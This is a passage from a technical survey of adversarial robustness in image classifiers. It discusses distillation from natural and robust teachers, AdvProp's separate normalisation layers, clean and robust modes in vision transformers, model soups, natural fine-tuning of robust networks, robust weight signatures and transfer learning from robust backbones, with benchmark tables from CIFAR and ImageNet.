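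A robust teacher doesn't guarantee a robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that some of the most robust teachers produced students less robust than networks trained with TRADES alone. Zi and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 student did best with a medium-sized teacher and became less robust with larger ones.

### Two teachers and helper examples

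Natural teachers tend to improve clean accuracy and robust teachers tend to improve robustness, so some methods use both. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) credits B-MTARD, one such method, with showing that two complementary teachers can improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Maroto and colleagues also combined the two kinds of teacher and could reach a wider range of trade-offs by changing the mixture. A single teacher adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget may be a simpler compromise. On CIFAR-10, a teacher trained with a budget of 2/255 produced a student with 86.59% clean and 45.42% robust accuracy, slightly better on both than a natural teacher's student.

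Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) use a natural model to teach the robust network where it may change its answer. They argue that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary unnecessarily far from the training images in some directions. Their method doubles the perturbation of an attacked image to create a "helper example", and labels it with the wrong class to which the natural model gives the highest probability. An attacked image of a cat keeps the label "cat" when the perturbation is within the budget, but the network might learn to classify the version with twice the perturbation as a dog. It then doesn't have to keep the same answer under changes well beyond the budget.

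In Zhou and Pei's tests, helper examples gave 82.54% clean accuracy and 50.10% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.40% and 48.72% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 4.0 points higher than with TRADES and robust accuracy was 0.5 points lower. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) produced helper examples with very little extra computation while generating the usual adversarial ones. Adding them to existing methods for preventing robust overfitting raised clean accuracy without reducing robust accuracy.

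## Shared weights, and the use of robust weights for natural tasks

In distillation, the natural and robust networks usually keep separate weights and pass on only predictions. A single network can also handle both clean and attacked images, with most of its weights trained on both and a small set reserved for each. In experiments with such networks, natural training gets most of the benefit. Clean accuracy can rise above that of ordinary natural training, while robust accuracy stays below that of pure adversarial training. Robust weights can also be a good starting point for new tasks that involve no attacker.

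### Separate normalisation layers

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which uses attacked images as extra training data to improve accuracy on clean ones. Xie and colleagues first tried training networks adversarially on ImageNet for 175 epochs and then switching to clean images, the opposite order to delayed adversarial training. EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, scored 0.3 points higher than with ordinary natural training, but the smaller B3 scored 0.2 points lower. The researchers suspected that the clean phase overwrote some of what the networks had learned in the adversarial phase, so AdvProp trains on both kinds of image at once.

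Like Waseda and colleagues' later method, AdvProp uses one set of batch normalisation layers for clean images and another for attacked ones, with all other weights shared. Each layer normalises its inputs with the batch's average and standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. Each training step generates attacked images with the adversarial layers in place, computes the clean loss with the clean layers and the adversarial loss with the adversarial layers, and updates the weights on the sum of the two losses. For EfficientNet-B7, the adversarial layers add only 0.5% to the number of weights. Xie and colleagues discard these layers after training.

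The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, with a training budget of 4/255.

| Network | Natural training | Mixed, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Training the ResNet-50 on both natural and attacked images lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points when the two kinds of image shared normalisation layers, but raised it slightly when each had its own. EfficientNet-B7 benefited from attacked images either way. For that network, separate layers made more difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs. Accuracy there was 37.7% with natural training, 40.4% with shared normalisation layers and 44.7% with AdvProp, which uses separate ones.

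The network has some robustness when it uses the adversarial normalisation layers, which are normally discarded. In a later reproduction, a ResNet-50 using these layers had over 34% robust accuracy at 4/255. However, the method needs much more computation than natural training. By Bartoldson and colleagues' way of counting, a training step with five PGD iterations takes about 16 forward passes, compared with 3 for a natural training step. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that the original method does much worse when its training is cut to 15 epochs to save computation.

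### One network with two modes

Xie and colleagues attribute AdvProp's success to keeping separate batch statistics for clean and attacked images. The two kinds of image have different averages inside the network, they argue, so a shared estimate fits neither. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, found that this can't be the main reason. They trained a ResNet-50 with shared statistics but separate learned scales and offsets, and it was about as robust as with fully separate normalisation layers. Networks using other kinds of normalisation, which don't rely on batch statistics, also lost their robustness unless the scales and offsets were separate. The network seems to need some separate trainable weights for each kind of image.

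A network needs very few separate weights to handle clean and attacked images in different modes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. It adds a classification token, which is the same for every image. Rebuffi and colleagues gave a ViT-B16 two versions of this token, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared everything else. Each version has 768 numbers, out of 86 million weights in the network, so the two modes share more than 99.999% of their weights. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, then accuracy under forty-step PGD at 4/255.

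| Training | Clean mode | Robust mode |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 82.64% / 0% | – |
| Adversarial | – | 76.88% / 56.19% |
| Mixed, separate normalisation weights | 83.63% / 0% | 77.65% / 50.02% |
| Mixed, separate token | 83.56% / 0.01% | 77.69% / 49.87% |

Swapping the 768 numbers in the classification token turns a network with no robustness into one that resists half of the attacks. In this version of the transformer, the final classifier averages the patch tokens and ignores the classification token, so that token can influence the answer only through the attention layers, where the patch tokens take in information from it. Rebuffi and colleagues have no theory of why such a small change has so large an effect.

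With every weight shared, the same mixed training gave 82.37% clean accuracy and no robustness. This doesn't prove that a fully shared network can't serve both goals, because the training attack had only two steps and Rebuffi and colleagues describe the collapse as a form of catastrophic overfitting. The equal-weight baseline of Xue and colleagues, which shared all its weights, kept 47% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Separate weights may have helped with the two-step attack by preventing the collapse, but they didn't prevent it with one-step attacks. In that case the robust mode had no robustness, and the clean mode's accuracy fell to about 81%, below that of ordinary natural training.

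Giving the clean loss 40% of the weight instead of half improved both modes. The clean mode reached 83.76% accuracy, 1.1 points more than natural training. The robust mode reached 78.25% clean and 52.19% robust accuracy, compared with 76.88% and 56.19% for pure adversarial training. Under a stronger mixture of attacks that included AutoAttack, the robust mode scored 49.55% and pure adversarial training 54.15%. Adding adversarial training thus improved the natural classifier, while adding natural training gave the robust classifier the usual trade-off of higher clean accuracy for lower robust accuracy.

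Clean accuracy also improved on datasets other than ImageNet. For smaller transformers trained from scratch, it rose from 94.63% to 97.07% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and from 79.21% to 81.27% on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. Too large a budget can remove the benefit. On SVHN, a budget of 1/255 raised clean accuracy by half a point, but 8/255 lowered it by 1.7 points.

The model reaches its best clean accuracy in one mode and its best robust accuracy in the other, so a user can't have both at once. The user has to choose the token that selects the mode before knowing whether an image has been tampered with, and an attacker would attack the clean mode if it were in use.

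### Averaging weights

A user who wants a compromise between the two modes can average their tokens, which makes what researchers call a model soup, a network with averaged weights. In the ViT-B16, changing the proportions of the mixture trades clean accuracy smoothly for robustness, and an equal mixture has 81.49% clean accuracy. The two tokens have a cosine similarity of only 0.14. Averaging the two modes' predictions instead gives a somewhat better trade-off but takes twice the computation, because each image must pass through the network twice.

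Averaging fails completely for networks trained separately. Rebuffi and colleagues mixed the weights of a natural and a robust ViT-B16 that had nothing in common but their architecture and data:

| Share of natural weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| 10% | 28.72% | 8.56% |
| 50% | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 82.64% | 0.00% |

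Guessing would give 0.1%. Averaging the networks probably fails because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If one network detects wheels with its first neuron and ears with its second, and the other does the reverse, the average has two neurons that each respond weakly to both. The failure doesn't mean the two networks learned different features.

The remedy is to start both networks from the same weights. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, started from a robust ViT-B16 and fine-tuned a copy on clean ImageNet images for up to three epochs. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so the natural and robust versions may share no exact values, but they stay close enough to average. Here too, interpolating between their weights smoothly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy, though the paper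 reports this only as a curve, without numbers. Croce and colleagues note that a short fine-tuning works well for turning a robust network into a natural one, or for adapting it to a different kind of attack, but not for making a natural network robust.

They also looked for mixtures that do well on images unlike the training data. They mixed the weights of the robust network, copies fine-tuned against two other kinds of attack, and a copy fine-tuned on clean images for 100 epochs. They tried 460 combinations and scored each on about a thousand labelled images from each of eight ImageNet test sets. The best all-round mixture had 82.49% accuracy on ImageNet itself and averaged 59.46% over the eight sets, compared with 82.64% and 55.84% for a naturally trained network. AdvProp's average was slightly higher, at 60.14%, and the token soup from Rebuffi and colleagues reached 61.23%. None of these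 figures is a robust accuracy, since the test images contain no attacks.

One of the eight sets contains pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and the correct answer is the shape. On this set, all the best mixtures gave the natural network a weight of −0.4, the lowest value allowed, which moved them away from the natural weights. The selected soup scored 67.03%, against 59.45% for the robust network and 30.47% for a natural one. Croce and colleagues suggest that subtracting natural weights reduces the reliance on texture that natural training produces.

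### Natural fine-tuning of a robust network

If robustness depends mainly on some layers, the others could be trained naturally without reducing robustness. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) proposes RiFT, a method that identifies the module, or group of layers, that matters least for robustness and fine-tunes only it on clean images. The rest of the network keeps its robust weights.

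The paper compares this with fine-tuning the last layer, all the layers, or the module most critical for robustness. Every choice improved clean accuracy, but only fine-tuning the least critical module preserved robustness. Fine-tuning the most critical one gave a worse trade-off than fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning several uncritical modules was no better than fine-tuning one. On harder classification tasks, every module became more critical and the gain shrank, so the method probably uses spare capacity that a network has only when the task is easy for it.

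The finding about the last layer contradicts an earlier result. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) reset the final layers of robust WideResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and retrained them on clean images. When they retrained only the last layer or two, robustness under twenty-step PGD survived and even rose slightly, but it dropped suddenly once they retrained more. They concluded that robustness is mostly in the features that the earlier layers compute.

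In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022), Carletti, Terzi and Susto repeated the experiment with more networks and budgets and found that the networks often lost their robustness. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after natural retraining of its last layer. The budgets are Euclidean, and the attack uses the same budget as the original training.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
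|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.3% → 88.8% | 68.3% → 67.2% |
| 1 | 80.1% → 82.5% | 51.4% → 46.8% |
| 2 | 64.4% → 72.2% | 33.4% → 20.4% |

The last layer has about 5,000 of this network's 11 million weights. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet also lost 4.4 points of robustness at a budget of 3, while gaining 1.2 points of clean accuracy. Xing and colleagues' frozen ResNet-18 was likewise 5.5 points less robust with a naturally trained last layer than with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore leaves some fragile but predictive signals in the features, and a last layer trained on clean images uses them. Carletti and colleagues suggest that these signals may be left over from early training, when the attack was too weak to remove them.

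Shafahi and colleagues also found a way to fine-tune all the weights on clean images without losing robustness. They add a penalty for moving the features away from the robust network's:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\big\|z_\theta(x)-z_{\text{robust}}(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $z$ is the network's output just before the last layer. The loss uses only clean images. Among the settings that clearly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, the one with the highest PGD accuracy raised clean accuracy from 59.87% to 61.38% and PGD accuracy from 22.76% to 23.95%. On CIFAR-10, the same setting raised both by about half a point. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gain in robustness on CIFAR-100 was only 0.2 points, so the improvement in clean accuracy is more reliable. As with RiFT, a robust network can undergo some further natural training without losing robustness if something preserves the important features.

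### Robust Weight Signatures

A more ambitious idea is to isolate what makes a network robust and add it to a natural network that never had robust training. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, start with two networks trained from the same initial weights $\theta_0$, one natural and one robust. Write $v_n$ and $v_r$ for the total change in the weights during natural and robust training. The signature is what remains of $v_r$ after removing its projection on $v_n$:

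$$s=v_r-\frac{v_r\cdot v_n}{\|v_n\|^2}\,v_n$$

The program then adds $\alpha s$ to the weights of a natural network with the same architecture, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the patch.

The linear classifier with one strong and one weak feature illustrates the intended effect. Its natural direction was $(1,\,0.1)$ and its adversarial direction was $(0.8,\,-0.1)$. Subtracting the adversarial direction's projection onto the natural one leaves about $(0.02,\,-0.18)$, which almost entirely reduces the weak feature's weight. Adding this remainder to the natural step keeps the strong feature and makes the weak feature's weight slightly negative.

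The method assumes that the weights encode ordinary knowledge of the data and robustness in nearly perpendicular directions. Cai and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat gross". The signature is constructed to be perpendicular to the natural change, so it discards any part of robustness that lies along that change. If a robust network's weights have moved less far in the natural direction, for example, the signature can't reproduce that difference. The assumption was still useful, because subtracting the natural weights from the robust ones gave less effective patches, especially when Cai and colleagues combined several patches.

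The experiments cover ordinary image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and deliberately leave out adversarial training. "Robust" here means trained on images with one kind of corruption. On CIFAR-10, a natural VGG-16, an older convolutional network, averaged 65.4% accuracy over 19 corruptions. With the matching signature in its first five layers, it averaged 84.8%. A signature from CIFAR-100 networks gave 83.0%, and one from TinyImageNet gave 71.4%. On the full ImageNet, the TinyImageNet signatures raised the average from 11.1% to 17.5% without any robust training on ImageNet.

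Clean accuracy stays at its original level only because the program removes the patch for clean images. The tests assume that the corruption in each image is known, so the program always adds the right signature. The method also needs a shared starting point, here a network already trained on ImageNet. Sharing the same random starting weights was not enough, because the two networks ended too far apart after training for the signatures to work.

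The results may not carry over to attacks. Fog doesn't depend on the network, but an attacker would compute a new perturbation for the patched network. The useful weights also seem to be in different layers. Corruption signatures are concentrated in the first few layers, and including later layers made the VGG-16 worse. In Gowda and colleagues' experiments on adversarial robustness, the first block could keep its natural weights, but the middle of the network had to change.

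### Robust weights on new natural tasks

The natural and adversarial tasks discussed so far have mostly used the same images. In transfer learning, a developer can take a network trained adversarially on ImageNet and adapt it to a new task using only clean images. Kornblith and colleagues had found that natural networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better, which would suggest that robust networks transfer worse because they are less accurate on ImageNet.

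Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite on 12 image classification tasks. They either trained a new last layer on frozen features or fine-tuned all the weights. Each cell lists clean accuracy with natural weights first and robust weights second.

| Task | Last layer only | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% / 95.5% | 97.7% / 98.7% |
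| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% / 81.2% | 86.2% / 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% / 44.2% | 86.2% / 86.3% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.9% / 85.2% | 86.5% / 87.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% / 92.1% | 94.4% / 94.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% / 73.6% | 86.6% / 87.3% |

With frozen features, robust weights did better than natural weights on every task, though on three of them by less than a quarter of a point. The two CIFAR tasks account for more than half of the average gain. With full fine-tuning, the average advantage shrank to 0.75 points. Robust backbones also improved object detection.

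The robust networks were clearly less accurate on ImageNet. For one architecture, the natural version scored 73.7% there and the robust version 56.8%, yet after transfer to CIFAR-10 the natural version scored 96.1% and the robust version 97.3%. Salman and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness both help transfer, but that increasing one usually reduces the other. When they held the budget fixed and varied the architecture, robust networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, as natural ones do.

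Most of the useful robust networks were only slightly robust. The best Euclidean budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other tasks. One explanation is that the tasks depend on details of different sizes. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet's size makes every detail large enough to survive a big perturbation, while telling aircraft models apart depends on finer detail. When Salman and colleagues first shrank every dataset's images to CIFAR size, the budget affected the tasks in much more similar ways.

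Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached the same conclusion independently, using a ResNet-50 and 14,400 fine-tuning runs on six datasets. Robust weights had the largest advantage when the new task had few training images, in the early epochs of fine-tuning, and on the datasets least like ImageNet (house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters). This suggests that robust features are less tied to the peculiarities of the original data.

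They also found that robust networks depend more on shape than natural ones do. On ImageNet pictures repainted with the textures of artworks, the robust network scored 20.1% without any fine-tuning and the natural one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on such pictures, the robust network scored 64.2% and the natural one 36.1%. Texture may be a better clue within ImageNet than across datasets, which would explain how a robust network can do worse on its original task but better on a new one.

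Shafahi and colleagues' results point the other way. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR images:

| Task | Natural weights | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% / 0.0% | 88.3% / 22.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.8% / 0.1% | 68.9% / 15.2% |

The second number in each cell is accuracy under PGD. Some robustness carried over to a new task without any adversarial examples from that task, but clean accuracy was lower. Utrera and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the attack used in the original training. Shafahi and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 5/255, while Utrera and colleagues found that a Euclidean budget of 3 gave better transfer than either $\ell_\infty$ budget they tried.

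The natural baselines differ too. With only the last layer retrained, Shafahi and colleagues' natural weights scored 9 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 13 points higher on CIFAR-100 than Salman and colleagues'. Salman and colleagues' robust weights would still beat these stronger baselines, but by 5 and 8 points instead of 14 and 21. The large gains on CIFAR should therefore count for less than the smaller ones elsewhere.

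### An asymmetry between the regimes

Frozen robust features work well for natural tasks, but frozen natural features gave almost no robustness in the experiments on adversarial fine-tuning. A few epochs are enough to turn a robust network into a good natural one, but not to make a natural network robust. This fits the view that robust features are, roughly, the part of the natural solution that survives attack. Natural training can reuse these features unchanged and quickly add fragile signals that raise accuracy, while adversarial training has to undo a natural network's reliance on such signals, which takes much longer.

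Adversarial pretraining needs extra computation, and a developer might do as well by using that computation for a larger natural network or more data. The new network also doesn't stay robust by default. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images with almost no penalty on changes to its features, its accuracy was 89.1% on clean images but only 0.6% under PGD attack.

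The advantage is also less clear for newer architectures. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned their ViT-B16s on clean images from five datasets. The table gives average accuracy.

| Pretraining on ImageNet | Last layer only | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 78.8% | 87.4% |
| Adversarial | 73.4% | 87.3% |
| Mixed, from the clean token | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Mixed, from the adversarial token | 72.7% | 88.4% |

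With full fine-tuning, purely adversarial pretraining was no better than natural pretraining, and with frozen features it was over five points worse. The robust ViT was trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and this choice of attack may again be part of the reason. Mixed pretraining was about a point better than either, which suggests that a transformer learns partly complementary things from the two regimes.

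It is still unknown whether robust weights would help natural tasks at the scale of the pretrained models of 2025 and 2026. Salman and colleagues found that robust networks transferred better as they became wider, while natural ones levelled off, so the advantage could grow with size. But the largest natural backbones were trained on far more images than the robust ones, and that variety may already make them less reliant on the quirks of a single dataset. The 2025 benchmark *A Guide to Robust Generalization* included both kinds of backbone but fine-tuned all of them adversarially, so its rankings don't show whether robust weights help natural tasks.
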